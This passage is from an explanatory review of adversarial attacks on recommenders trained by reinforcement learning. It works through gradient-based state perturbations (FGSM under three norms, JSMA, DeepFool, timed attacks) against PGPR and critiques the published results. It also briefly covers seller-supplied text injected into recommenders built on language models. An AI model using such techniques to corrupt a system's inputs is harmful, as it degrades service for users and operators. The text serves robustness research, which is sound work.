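# Perturbation and counterfactual attacks on recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning

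## Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning and the points where they can be attacked

A recommender system picks a few items for a particular user from a catalogue too large to read through, such as a shop's products, a platform's videos or a collection of news stories. In reinforcement learning, software called an agent acts, receives a number called a reward that measures how well the action turned out, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. This is a common way to train interactive recommenders, which recommend step by step and use each response from the user to choose the next item.

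A recommender trained by reinforcement learning bases its recommendations on a state, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) computed from the user, the items and the history so far. Anyone who can alter those numbers can alter the recommendations. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection on Reinforcement Learning-Based Interactive Recommender Systems* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds small computed changes to the state. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Recommender Systems* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022; preprint December 2021) adds a second kind of attack, which replaces part of one state with part of another. Both papers attack the same recommender on the same data.

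### Recommendation as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually model a recommender trained by reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the action taken in it. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems*, treat the recommender as the agent and the user as the environment that responds to its recommendations.

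Suppose a customer bought a shampoo last month and now opens the shop again. The first state, s₁, encodes that purchase and nothing from today. The policy, the rule that gives each possible recommendation a probability in a given state, assigns most of the probability to a conditioner. The shop displays the conditioner as its action, a₁. She scrolls past it, so the reward, r₁, is 0.

The second state, s₂, includes the ignored conditioner. If the recommender showed a hair oil, she would click on it, for a reward of 0.3, and then leave. If it showed a hairbrush, she would click on it for a reward of only 0.2, but she would start thinking about hairdryers. The recommender shows the hairbrush. The third state, s₃, includes her click on the brush. The recommender now shows a hairdryer, and she buys it, which gives a reward of 1.

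Training aims at the discounted sum of these rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9 the visit is worth 0 + 0.18 + 0.81 = 0.99. To choose well at each step, many recommenders also learn a value function Q(s, a), their own estimate of the reward that follows from recommendation a in state s. It should satisfy

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = E[rₜ + γQ(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)],

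where E stands for the average over what may happen next. At the second step the brush has the value 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, and the oil has 0.3. A related function, V(s), gives the value of the state itself, which is the average of Q over the actions that the policy might take there.

A multi-armed bandit, the main alternative, would have shown the oil, because it treats every recommendation as a separate decision. Cao and colleagues say that a bandit estimates value from the action alone, while reinforcement learning estimates it from the action and state together. That is accurate for the plainest bandits, but contextual bandits also take the user's features into account. Neither kind of bandit considers how today's recommendation affects the next state. Setting γ to 0 in the formula above has the same result, because only the immediate reward then counts.

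Because later steps depend on earlier ones, an attacker can spoil more than one recommendation by altering a single state vector. Suppose someone falsifies s₂ so that the policy shows the oil. The shopper clicks and leaves, so the recommender never reaches the state in which it would have offered the hairdryer, and the shop loses two good recommendations.

### PGPR, the system under attack

The recommender in both founding studies is PGPR (Policy-Guided Path Reasoning), which Xian, Fu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Reinforcement Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Explainable Recommendation*. It runs on a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each link is a named relation between two entities. The entities are users, items, brands, categories and feature words taken from reviews. The relations include purchases, mentions of a word in a review, and membership of a category. The agent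 starts at a user and follows links until it reaches an item. That item becomes a candidate for recommendation, and the path serves as its explanation. In one of the paper's examples, the path runs from a user to a shampoo she had bought, then to the word "nourish" in the shampoo's reviews, and then to a conditioner whose reviews also contain that word.

Before the agent learns to walk, PGPR gives every entity and every relation an embedding, a learned vector of 100 numbers. Training arranges these vectors so that a user's vector plus the vector for "purchase" points towards the items that the user bought. The score of an item i for a user u is

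f(u, i) = (u + p) · i + bᵢ,

where p is the embedding of the purchase relation, the dot is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and bᵢ is a learned constant for the item. Only relations between vectors enter the score. Rotating all the embeddings together would leave every score as it was and change nearly every coordinate, so the thirty-seventh number in the shampoo's vector does not stand for its price, its scent or anything else a person could name.

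The state at step t joins four embeddings end to end: the user, the entity where the agent now stands, the previous entity, and the relation the agent followed between them. Each embedding has 100 dimensions, so the state has 400. When the agent stands at "nourish", for instance, the state consists of the vectors for the shopper, "nourish", the shampoo and "described by". The last two embeddings record the agent's most recent move. When Xian and colleagues trained a version without them, the main accuracy score on beauty products fell from 5.449 to 3.236.

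An action in PGPR is a choice of the next link. Some entities have thousands of links, so a scoring rule first cuts the list to at most 250. The state then passes through two neural network layers, of 512 and 256 units, which feed two outputs, a probability for each of the 250 possible moves and an estimate of V(s). PGPR therefore has no Q(s, a) of its own, although the formulas in both attack papers use Q.

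The agent receives a reward only at the end of the walk. If it stops at an item, the reward is that item's score f(u, i) divided by the highest score of any item for that user, with negative results set to 0. If it stops anywhere else, the reward is 0. At recommendation time, PGPR uses beam search to follow many promising paths at once, keeps those that end at an item, and ranks the items by this reward.

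Xian and colleagues limit a path to three hops, which means at most four entities. The attack papers use paths of length 4, so length there presumably means the number of entities.

PGPR is an interactive recommender only in a loose sense, which neither attack paper discusses. Its three steps are hops inside a graph, and the agent receives no clicks or purchases from the user during the walk. Even the final reward is computed from embeddings. Experiments on PGPR can therefore show how tampering with a vector of embeddings affects a policy network and how a wrong first hop spoils the hops after it, but not how a shopper reacts to a bad recommendation or how that reaction affects the next one.

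### The shared data and measures

Both attack papers use three sets of Amazon reviews from 1996 to 2014, as released by Xian and colleagues. The data is split at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. To save time, they produce altered states only for the first 10,000 users in each set.

Four measures, all in per cent, compare the ten best-ranked items for each user with the purchases held back for testing:

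- Precision is the share of the ten recommended items that the user bought.
- Recall is the share of the user's held-back purchases that appear among the ten.
- Hit ratio is the share of users for whom at least one of the ten is a held-back purchase.
- NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also takes account of rank: a hit at rank k counts 1/log₂(k + 1), so 1 in first place and 0.29 in tenth, and the total is divided by the highest total possible for that user.

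On the Beauty dataset, PGPR's published scores are 1.707% for precision, 8.324% for recall, 14.401% for hit ratio and 5.449% for NDCG. These scores are low, though they are higher than those of the seven other recommenders in the published comparison. Only about one user in seven gets a list containing an item they bought in the test data, so an attack on PGPR degrades recommendations that already fail for most users.

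| | Beauty | Cellphones | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 22,363 | 27,879 | 39,387 |
| Items | 12,101 | 10,429 | 23,033 |
| NDCG without attack, Xian and colleagues | 5.449 | 5.042 | 2.858 |
| NDCG without attack, Cao and colleagues | 4.654 | not given | not given |
| NDCG without attack, Wang and colleagues | 5.449 | 3.559 | 3.104 |

The last three rows need some care because the unattacked baselines for Beauty differ. Wang and colleagues report a baseline that matches the published PGPR figures exactly on all four measures, while Cao and colleagues report a lower one. The two papers print identical results for the attacks they have in common, so the apparent damage on Beauty depends partly on which baseline the reader uses.

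The lower figure is probably the better match. The published PGPR settings for Beauty allow at most 25 × 5 × 1 = 125 paths per user, but the attack papers report an average of 127.51, so they seem to have sampled or counted paths differently. The sampling choice matters because changing only the sampling sizes made NDCG on Beauty range from 4.596 to 5.926 in Xian and colleagues' own tests.

### Reinforcement learning in recommenders today

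Much current work applies reinforcement learning to generative recommenders, which write out the next item as a short string of tokens, much as a language model writes words. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls reinforcement learning after supervised training "standard practice" for such models and lists systems from Taobao, Tmall, JD, Pinterest and Kuaishou that use it or a close relative. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), its model handles 25% of requests in Kuaishou's main apps. *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping recommender that serves over 400 million daily users and takes its reward from a separate ranking model. A popular training method, GRPO, samples a group of candidate items and scores each against the others, which removes the need for a value function, as *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning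 in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) notes. In *Beyond Static LLM Policies* (2025), a language model instead supplies demonstrations from which a separate policy learns, so the shop need not call the language model for every request. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that one version of GRPO raised some reward scores offline but did not significantly change the main measures of user engagement in a live test. In the basic GRPO set-up, each step generates one token of a single item and the reward comes after that item is complete, so these models, like PGPR, take several steps without user feedback in between.

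### Where an attacker can get in

Altering the state directly takes the deepest access. The attacker has to reach some place between the code that computes the vector and the policy that reads it, such as a link between two servers, a cache or the memory of a running program. Wang and colleagues point to man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone intercepts a connection and rewrites what passes over it, in this case the connection between the recommender and its users. But that connection normally carries clicks and web pages. The operator would have no reason to send the 400 numbers in PGPR's state outside its own servers, so tampering with them would take a break-in or an insider. An intruder with that much access could also rewrite the list of recommendations itself, although a list that the real policy has produced from a false state may attract less notice than one inserted afterwards.

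Recommenders built on language models keep part of the state as text, which makes that part easier for an attacker to reach. *DrunkAgent* (2025) reproduces the prompt of one such system, AgentCF. The prompt contains a summary of the user's tastes and a description of each candidate item. Where sellers supply the descriptions, they can put text into the recommender's input without breaking into the system.

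An attacker can add or change clicks in the user's history, so that the recommender correctly computes the state from false data. This requires control of the user's account, device or connection, but no access to the operator's servers. *Potent but Stealthy* (2025) studies this approach, under the name of profile pollution, against recommenders that predict the next item from the order of earlier ones. This access is easier to get than access to the state vector, but it gives the attacker less freedom. False clicks can produce only states that some sequence of real items would produce, whereas an attacker who edits the vector directly can change a single coordinate by a hundredth.

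Tampering with the reward works only while the recommender is learning, because a trained policy does not use the reward to choose recommendations. If the reward comes from clicks and ratings, any account holder can falsify a small part of it. If a ranking model supplies the reward, as in Li and colleagues' shopping service, the attacker must tamper with that model or the data it relies on. PGPR calculates its reward from embeddings, so an attacker would have to change the data from which those embeddings are learned.

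The remaining point of attack is the training data, which requires the least access: a batch of fake accounts that buy, click or review items may be enough. This is called poisoning, but it has no effect until the operator next trains the model.

*CheatAgent* (2025) makes the standard distinction between test-time and training-time attacks. A test-time attack, also called evasion, changes the inputs to a trained recommender but not the recommender itself. A training-time attack changes what the recommender learns. Changes to the state or to one user's history are normally test-time attacks, while false rewards and fake accounts are normally training-time attacks. Chen and colleagues, in their 2021 survey, treat the ability to keep learning while in use as a main attraction of reinforcement learning. The distinction is less clear for recommenders that do this, because a false click changes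 the next state immediately and the policy at its next update.

What an attacker knows is separate from what the attacker can change. Somebody may have a copy of the model's parameters but be unable to write to the state, or may control a shopper's account and know nothing about the model. The US standards institute NIST classifies attackers by knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* summarises the scheme as running from white-box attackers, who know the system fully, to black-box attackers, who have limited access. A white-box attacker on a recommender has the parameters and can use them to compute gradients, which give the effect of a small change in each input number on the output. A black-box attacker can send inputs and observe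 the resulting recommendations.

Wang and colleagues classify their work as test-time white-box attacks. Their gradient-based attacks, like those of Cao and colleagues, rest on the strong assumptions that the attacker fully knows the policy and can change its state. *GuardAgent* (2026), which deals with recommenders built on language models, considers such inside knowledge generally unavailable in practice. The attackers it considers send queries, read public interactions and item descriptions, and change only the input text.

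## Attacks that add a computed change to the state

A perturbation attack adds a vector δ to the state s without changing the trained recommender. The policy then chooses what to recommend based on s + δ instead of s. The attacker looks for the δ that does the most harm within some limit on its size.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

Wang and colleagues define the attack as the choice of δ that minimises

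R_T = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where rₜ = Q(sₜ + δ, aₜ) and aₜ comes from π*(aₜ | sₜ + δ),

subject to S(sₜ, sₜ + δ) ≤ l.

T is the number of steps, π* is the trained policy, S measures the distance between the true state and the altered one, and l is the limit on that distance. At each step, the policy takes the altered state as input and selects a recommendation, and the value function Q assigns that recommendation a value. The attacker tries to minimize the sum of these values.

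The values come from the recommender's own value function, not from the user, so a δ can satisfy the definition without doing harm. In the earlier example, the hairbrush had a value of 1.1 for the shopper and the hair oil 0.3. A harmful δ would make the policy show the oil. But Q is also computed from the altered state, so a δ that keeps the hairbrush in first place and lowers its estimated value to 0.2 satisfies the formula better. This δ does no harm, because the shopper still sees the hairbrush and the shop loses nothing.

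*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in an attack on a simulated robot. The policy receives the altered state, but the value function scores the resulting action in the true state, so an attack succeeds only if it makes the agent act worse.

Wang and colleagues compute the gradient of a loss, J(Qₜ, Qₜ₋₁ + rₜ), and move the state in the direction that increases it, rather than solving their minimisation problem directly. Training reduces this loss, which measures the Bellman error, the mismatch between a value estimate and the target it should equal. The usual target is rₜ + γQₜ₊₁, as in the equation for Q given earlier, but the printed formula uses the previous estimate, Qₜ₋₁, and omits the discount factor.

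A larger Bellman error does not necessarily mean a lower reward. If J is the usual squared difference (Q − y)², where y is the target, its gradient is 2(Q − y) times the gradient of Q. The attack's stated goal is a low Q, but the computed step raises Q when it is already above the target and lowers it only when it is already below.

Wang and colleagues cite *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) as a precedent for attacking through the value network. That paper uses a different loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the policy gives to its most probable action, so a step that increases the loss makes that action less likely. For agents that output values instead of probabilities, Huang and colleagues first converted the values into probabilities.

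An attack on the value estimate can still change PGPR's recommendations, because PGPR computes its action probabilities and its value estimate from the same 256 hidden numbers. Any change to the estimate requires a change in some of those numbers, which usually shifts the probabilities too. But the gradient does not control which actions become more or less likely.

### The fast gradient sign method under three limits

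The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one gradient computation per state. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks on deep learning, says that early work in reinforcement learning used such one-step attacks because reinforcement learning already requires heavy computation.

Let g be the gradient of J at the current state, with one number for each of the d coordinates. For a small change,

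J(s + δ) ≈ J(s) + g · δ.

The attacker now has to make g · δ as large as the limit allows, and the best δ depends on how the size of δ is measured.

- The l∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. If no coordinate may change by more than ε, the best choice is δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ). Every coordinate moves by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. J rises by ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|.
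- The l2 norm is the ordinary length of the vector. Among all vectors of length B, the one that points in the same direction as g has the largest product with it, so δ = B g/‖g‖₂. J rises by B‖g‖₂.
- The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. One unit of change in coordinate i raises J by |gᵢ|, so the attacker gains most by spending the whole budget B on the coordinate with the largest |gᵢ|. J rises by B times that largest value.

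Huang and colleagues set the budget to ε for l∞, ε√d for l2 and εd for l1. These are the norms of a d-dimensional vector whose coordinates all equal ε.

Suppose the state has only four coordinates, the gradient is (0.8, −0.1, 0.3, 0.05) and ε is 0.1.

| Limit | Budget | Change added to the state | Rise in J, to first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.125 |
| l2 | 0.2 | (0.186, −0.023, 0.070, 0.012) | 0.172 |
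| l1 | 0.4 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.32 |

At the same ε, the l1 attack raises the loss more than two and a half times as much as the l∞ attack. For any gradient, the l1 attack raises the loss most and the l∞ attack least, unless all the coordinates of the gradient have the same size, in which case the three attacks tie. This is because any δ that meets the l∞ limit also meets the l2 limit, and any δ that meets the l2 limit also meets the l1 limit, so an attacker under the l1 limit has the most options.

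The possible gap grows with the number of coordinates. PGPR's state has 400, so ε = 0.1 gives an l1 budget of 40, all of which can go into one coordinate. Images do not allow this because pixel values are bounded. The Atari policies that Huang and colleagues attacked read 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 brightness values between 0 and 1, so no value can change by more than 1. With ε = 0.001, the l1 budget is about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white, and the attacker has to spread it over several pixels in order of their gradients. In one of the paper's examples from Pong, the altered pixels form a second, false ball.

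A coordinate of an embedding has no such built-in maximum. Wang and colleagues' formula for the l1 attack perturbs the dimension with the highest gradient but doesn't specify by how much. If they used Huang and colleagues' budget, the attack they label ε = 0.1 adds or subtracts 40 in a single coordinate. Neither attack paper reports the normal range of a coordinate, so a reader cannot tell how far outside that range the change would push it.

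### JSMA and DeepFool

The other two perturbation attacks in the founding studies date from 2016 and come from research on image classifiers. They use gradients of the policy's outputs instead of the gradient of the value loss, so they directly target the choice of action.

JSMA stands for Jacobian-based saliency map attack. Applied to a policy, it works as follows:

1. The attacker picks a target, which is an action that the policy does not currently prefer.
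2. The attacker computes the Jacobian, a table of the effect of each state coordinate on the score of each possible action.
3. Each coordinate receives a saliency. This is 0 if raising the coordinate would lower the target's score or raise the combined score of the other actions. Otherwise it is the rise in the target's score multiplied by the fall in the others' combined score.
4. The attacker changes the coordinate with the highest saliency by a fixed amount, then repeats the calculation until the target comes first or the permitted number of changes runs out.

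Suppose that raising coordinate 17 by one unit adds 0.3 to the target's score and subtracts 0.2 from the others, so its saliency is 0.06. Raising coordinate 52 would add 0.5 to the target's score, but it would also add 0.1 to the others, so its saliency is 0.

DeepFool looks for the smallest change to the input that will change the output, without targeting a particular new output. It approximates the boundaries between possible outputs as straight and repeatedly shifts the input towards the closest one, as Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) explain in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

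1. For each alternative action, the attacker computes how far its score lies below that of the preferred action, and the gradient of this gap.
2. Dividing the gap by the length of its gradient gives an estimate of how far the state must move before the alternative overtakes.
3. The attacker moves the state straight towards the alternative with the shortest distance.
4. Real boundaries curve, so the attacker recomputes everything at the new point and continues until the preferred action changes.

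Suppose the preferred move scores 2 points higher than move B and 1 point higher than move C. The gap to B has a gradient of length 4, and the gap to C has a gradient of length 1. Dividing each gap by its gradient length gives estimated distances of 0.5 for B and 1 for C, so DeepFool pushes the state toward B even though C's score is closer.

Both methods are slow on a recommender. A state in PGPR can have 250 possible moves and therefore 249 boundaries to compare. Cao and Wang and their colleagues reduced the work for DeepFool by sampling from the gradients. For JSMA, they multiplied the terms for the "target label" and the "temporal label" (presumably the current action) and report that this saved 0.32 seconds per iteration. They do not give the step size, the number of coordinates JSMA could change, or the rule for choosing its target, so readers cannot compare the strength of these two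 attacks with that of the FGSM attacks.

The study by Cao and colleagues reports FGSM-based and strategically timed attacks as well as JSMA and DeepFool, although Chen and colleagues criticise it in their 2021 survey for considering only the first two.

### What the attacks did to PGPR

Wang and colleagues used ε = 0.1 for the l1 attack, 0.5 for l∞ and 1.0 for l2. The table gives NDCG, the measure that accounts for rank, and its percentage change. For Beauty, it shows the change from both baselines, Wang and colleagues' 5.449 and Cao and colleagues' 4.654.

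| Attack | Beauty | Change from 5.449 | Change from 4.654 | Cellphones, from 3.559 | Clothing, from 3.104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 2.695 | −50.5% | −42.1% | 2.146 (−39.7%) | 1.765 (−43.1%) |
| l∞ | 2.830 | −48.1% | −39.2% | 2.495 (−29.9%) | 1.449 (−53.3%) |
| l2 | 4.567 | −16.2% | −1.9% | 3.000 (−15.7%) | 3.136 (+1.0%) |
| JSMA | 2.984 | −45.2% | −35.9% | not given | not given |
| DeepFool | 3.280 | −39.8% | −29.5% | not given | not given |

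The l1 attack was the strongest on Beauty and Cellphones, and the l∞ attack was the strongest on Clothing. In plainer terms, the l1 attack on Beauty cut the share of users with at least one correct item among their ten from about 14% to 6.6%. (The counterfactual attack, which takes values from another state, lowered NDCG on Beauty only to 5.324.)

The choice of baseline changes the results for l1, l∞, JSMA and DeepFool by eight to ten percentage points, but those attacks are damaging with either baseline. The l2 attack reduced the recommender's NDCG by a sixth relative to the baseline of 5.449, but had almost no effect relative to 4.654.

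The other measures are another reason to prefer the lower baseline. Compared with Wang and colleagues' baseline, the l2 attack reduced recall by 21.3% but precision by only 3.2%. Both measures count the same correct items, so the falls could differ this much only if the attack mainly affected users with few purchases in the test data. Compared with Cao and colleagues' baseline, recall fell by 0.3%, precision by 1.3%, hit ratio by 1.7% and NDCG by 1.9%, as expected if the attack had hardly any effect.

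The two Beauty baselines may cover different users. The attacks covered only the first 10,000 users, whereas the higher baseline is the figure Xian and colleagues published for all 22,363. If the first 10,000 tend to have more purchases in the test data, ten recommendations can cover a smaller share of those purchases. Recall would then be lower while the hit ratio and precision stayed much the same, which is how the baselines differ. In that case, the true damage on Beauty is about 42% for l1 and 39% for l∞. For Cellphones and Clothing, Wang and colleagues' baselines do not match the published ones, so they probably come from the team's own runs and make a fairer comparison.

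PGPR's search also affects what an attack can do. With the published settings for Beauty, the search follows the 25 most probable first moves, then 5 from each of those and then 1. If an attacker changes only the policy's input vector, the scores that rank the final items stay correct. A good item drops out of the final list when the search no longer reaches it or finds other items with higher scores. Swapping the two most probable first moves has no effect because PGPR follows both, so the successful attacks must have rearranged the probabilities far more than that.

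The most serious omission in the perturbation experiments is that neither paper compares its attacks with random changes of the same size. A shift of 40 in one coordinate, or of 0.5 in all 400, might ruin the recommendations whatever its direction. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) found FGSM orders of magnitude more effective than random noise against an agent that plays Pong. The same may hold for PGPR, but the published scores do not separate the effect of using the gradient from the effect of the change's size.

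The scores also apply to an attacker who has the model's parameters. Huang and colleagues tested attacks without the target's parameters on four Atari games by computing perturbations on one policy and applying them to another trained separately on the same game. The attacks became weaker when the attacker knew less, and weaker still when the two policies came from different training algorithms, but they still caused significant damage in most games. The l1 attacks lost almost no strength for most combinations of game and algorithm. An attacker who can alter a recommender's state but has no access to its parameters might therefore train a substitute and compute the perturbations on that. The substitute would also need the same embeddings, however, because recommenders trained separately can represent the same item with quite different vectors, whereas Atari agents playing the same game receive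 the same pixels as input.

### Attack strength and the weak l2 attack

Wang and colleagues varied ε and found that all the measures fell as it rose from 0. The l1 attack showed a similar pattern to the l∞ attack, but with more abrupt changes, and the l2 attack did the least damage at every setting. On Clothing, the l∞ attack caught up with the l1 attack once ε passed 0.3. On Cellphones, the l∞ attack became less effective as ε rose above 0.1, so the 29.9% fall in the table, measured at ε = 0.5, is not the largest it could cause on that dataset.

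A stronger attack can do less harm because FGSM computes the gradient only once, at the original state. The gradient describes the loss near that state, so a large step can pass over the region of high loss and land where the policy chooses better again. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a common alternative, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Neither of the founding studies tested PGD.

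The weakness of the l2 attack is harder to explain. First-order theory predicts that it is stronger than the l∞ attack at equal ε, and in the main experiment it had twice the ε. Cao and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to the method's small disturbance. But the formula in the preprint by Wang and colleagues includes the factor √d, which is 20 for PGPR, so the l2 perturbation at ε = 1.0 should have a length of 20. The l∞ perturbation at ε = 0.5 has a length of only 10, yet it cut NDCG by about two fifths even against the lower baseline.

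The program may have left out √d. The l2 perturbation would then have a length of 1, about 0.05 per coordinate, a tenth of what the l∞ attack added. This would fit Cao and colleagues' explanation, but not a further test in which Wang and colleagues raised ε to 20 and saw no improvement. Even without √d, the perturbation in that test would have been twice as long as the l∞ one.

Another possible cause is that the theory ranks the attacks by their effect on the value loss, while the experiment measures NDCG, which depends on the policy's choices. An l2 perturbation stays close to the gradient and barely changes the coordinates that have little effect on the value estimate, whereas an l∞ perturbation changes every coordinate by the full ε. In the four-coordinate example, the last coordinate moves by 0.1 under l∞ and by 0.012 under l2. Some coordinates with a small gradient may strongly affect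 the policy's next choice, in which case l∞ would do damage that the theory leaves out. This would not explain the success of l1, which changes only one coordinate. Perhaps l1 succeeds because the changed value lies far outside the values in the network's training data.

This account fits the result at ε = 1.0 better than the result at ε = 20. With the √d factor, the perturbation at ε = 20 has a length of 400, which should move even coordinates with small gradients a long way. A numerical fault could explain why the attack had no effect. The l2 formula divides by the length of the gradient, and programs often add a small constant to that length, or set a minimum for it, to avoid dividing by zero. If the gradient is tiny, this safeguard keeps the perturbation tiny for any reasonable ε. The sign function avoids this problem because it returns 1 or −1 for any nonzero number. On Beauty, the maximum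 mean discrepancy between attacked and normal recommendations was 0.016 for l2, against 0.604 for l1, so the policy's output does look almost untouched by the l2 attack. On Cellphones, however, the l2 attack lowered all four measures by between 15% and 20%, so its effect cannot have been negligible on every dataset.

A perturbation that changes nothing even at ε = 20 is a reason to check the code before concluding, as Wang and colleagues do, that attacks on embeddings behave differently from attacks on pixels. Their conclusion may be right, but printing the actual length of δ for each attack would largely settle whether a coding error explains the result.

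The same uncertainty affects any ranking of the three FGSM attacks. Assuming Huang and colleagues' budgets, the perturbations in the table of results have these sizes:

| Attack | Largest change in one coordinate | Length | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1, ε = 0.1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| l∞, ε = 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 200 |
| l2, ε = 1.0 | between 1 and 20 | 20 | between 20 and 400 |

The l1 attack has the smallest ε in the experiment but makes by far the largest change to any one coordinate. Wang and colleagues say that it performs best, but the ε values in their comparison mean different things for different attacks. A fair comparison would need a common measure of the downside to the attacker, such as the risk of discovery.

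### Choosing when to attack

An attacker does not have to alter every state. Lin and colleagues point out that most moments in a game do not matter much. In Pong, a wrong move loses the point only when it comes just before the ball arrives. Changing fewer states also gives a defender fewer chances to notice the attack.

They describe the attacker's choice with a switch bₜ, which is 1 if the attacker changes the state at step t and 0 otherwise. The altered state is sₜ + bₜδₜ, and the attacker minimises the total reward while the number of switches set to 1 stays below a limit. An episode of L steps allows 2^L combinations, and each one changes the states that follow, so finding the best combination is impractical. Lin and colleagues instead use the policy's own confidence as a guide. They compute

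c(sₜ) = max π(a | sₜ) − min π(a | sₜ),

the gap between the probabilities of the most and least preferred actions, and attack only when it reaches a chosen threshold. A policy that strongly prefers one action has probably learned that the others are costly. When it does attack, this strategically timed attack pushes the agent towards the action it likes least. On five Atari games it reduced the reward as much as an attack on every step while attacking only a quarter as often.

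*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* reports that, in Pong, using the agent's value function to decide when to inject a perturbation was more efficient than perturbing every frame.

For recommenders, Cao and colleagues changed the rule to attack when p₀ − p₁ exceeds a threshold, where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the two most likely actions. The change makes sense when there are many actions. With 250 actions, the least likely one has a probability near 0, so Lin and colleagues' gap is roughly p₀. By that measure, a policy that gives two actions probabilities of 0.45 and 0.44 is as decisive as one that gives its most likely action 0.45 and every other action at most 0.05. The difference p₀ − p₁ is 0.01 in the first case and at least 0.40 in the second.

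On Beauty and Clothing, timed attacks on a third to a half of the steps significantly reduced all four measures. Attacks at random moments did less damage at comparable frequencies. Cao and colleagues describe the timed attack as performing comparably to one on every step. A path in PGPR has only three hops, so the saving is modest. The timed attack alters an average of 1 to 1.5 states per path instead of 3.

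The new rule also fits PGPR's search imperfectly. At the last hop, the search follows only the most probable move, so the gap between the top two moves determines whether a small change can redirect it. At the first hop, the search keeps 25 moves, so the attacker needs to know whether good moves could fall below twenty-fifth place, and the gap between the top two gives little information about that. A rule based on the cut-off at each hop might need even fewer attacks, but neither paper tried one.

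Attacking only at selected steps does not reduce the access an attack requires, because the attacker must still read the policy's probabilities at every step to decide whether to change the state. It does make the attack harder to detect once the changes are rare enough, as the detection experiments later confirmed.

### Varying the strength from state to state

Strategic timing turns the attack on or off. More recent methods also vary the attack's strength and which state coordinates it changes. They target simulated robots, whose states have interpretable coordinates such as joint angles.

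*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) begins with the example of a wheeled robot that must reach a goal without hitting hazards. An attack that spread its changes evenly over all the robot's sensor readings barely affected the robot. An attack with the same perturbation budget, concentrated on the readings from the front, made it run into hazards and miss the goal.

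STAR uses gradients and a little random noise to set the direction of the change. A separate neural network produces a mask, a set of weights that determines how much of the change each coordinate of the current state receives. This network is trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the negative of the robot's, so it can find changes that do little immediate harm but cause the robot problems later. FGSM cannot do this because it uses only one state at a time.

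On a simulated four-legged robot called Aliengo, with ε = 0.025, the attacks reduced the average reward as follows:

| Attack | Fall in reward |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.5% |
| FGSM | 13.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 25.5% |
| DI²-FGSM, 20 steps | 28.4% |
| STAR | 33.9% |

DI²-FGSM is FGSM with repeated steps and a random transformation of the input before each one. Most of its improvement over plain FGSM comes from taking many steps, which requires no learned mask. Learning where to attack adds about 5.5 percentage points to the best of the older methods, and about 7 on a second robot, ANYmal. For recommenders, the gain from repeated steps suggests that the single-step attacks on PGPR may understate what the same attacker could do with more computation.

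Schott and colleagues also vary the strength, but their attacks are for use in training, where an agent learns nothing if the attack makes the task impossible. In their example, an agent in open country can recover from a badly distorted view of its surroundings, but the same distortion on a narrow bridge makes it fall. A fixed ε would therefore be too weak in open country or too strong on the bridge.

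Their rule keeps a fraction α of the possible reward within reach. If V_normal is the value without an attack and V_worst is the value under the strongest permitted attack, the value under the chosen attack must be at least

(1 − α)V_worst + αV_normal.

With V_normal = 1, V_worst = 0.2 and α = 0.6, the minimum is 0.68. The attacker gets the direction of the change from an ordinary gradient method and then tries 40 strengths, each three quarters of the one before. A learned value function estimates the remaining reward at each strength, and the attacker finds the largest strength whose estimated reward stays above the minimum. It then picks the strength to apply at random, usually below that value and occasionally above it. In tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a smaller α led to stronger attacks on average and lower rewards, as intended.

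In PGPR, such a rule might allow a large change where many links lead to suitable items and only a small change where few do. An attacker who only wants to do damage could reverse the rule and make the largest changes in the states where the user has the fewest good alternatives.

Finer control of an attack's strength does not guarantee that it will succeed. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most earlier attacks keep the altered state within a distance ε of the true one, usually in the l∞ norm, and that defences based on diffusion models can weaken such attacks even when ε is large.

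## What "counterfactual" means for an altered input

Wang and colleagues' other attack, which they call counterfactual, replaces part of a shopper's state with part of another state. The work they cite in support uses the word in three ways. In causal inference, a counterfactual is a calculation of what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. In research on explaining automated decisions, it is the smallest change to an input that would have changed the decision. In reinforcement learning, counterfactual data are new training examples pieced together from recorded ones.

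### Pearl's counterfactual

The causal definition of a counterfactual comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It requires a structural causal model, which consists of a set of variables, a graph of which variables cause which, and an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything the model leaves out.

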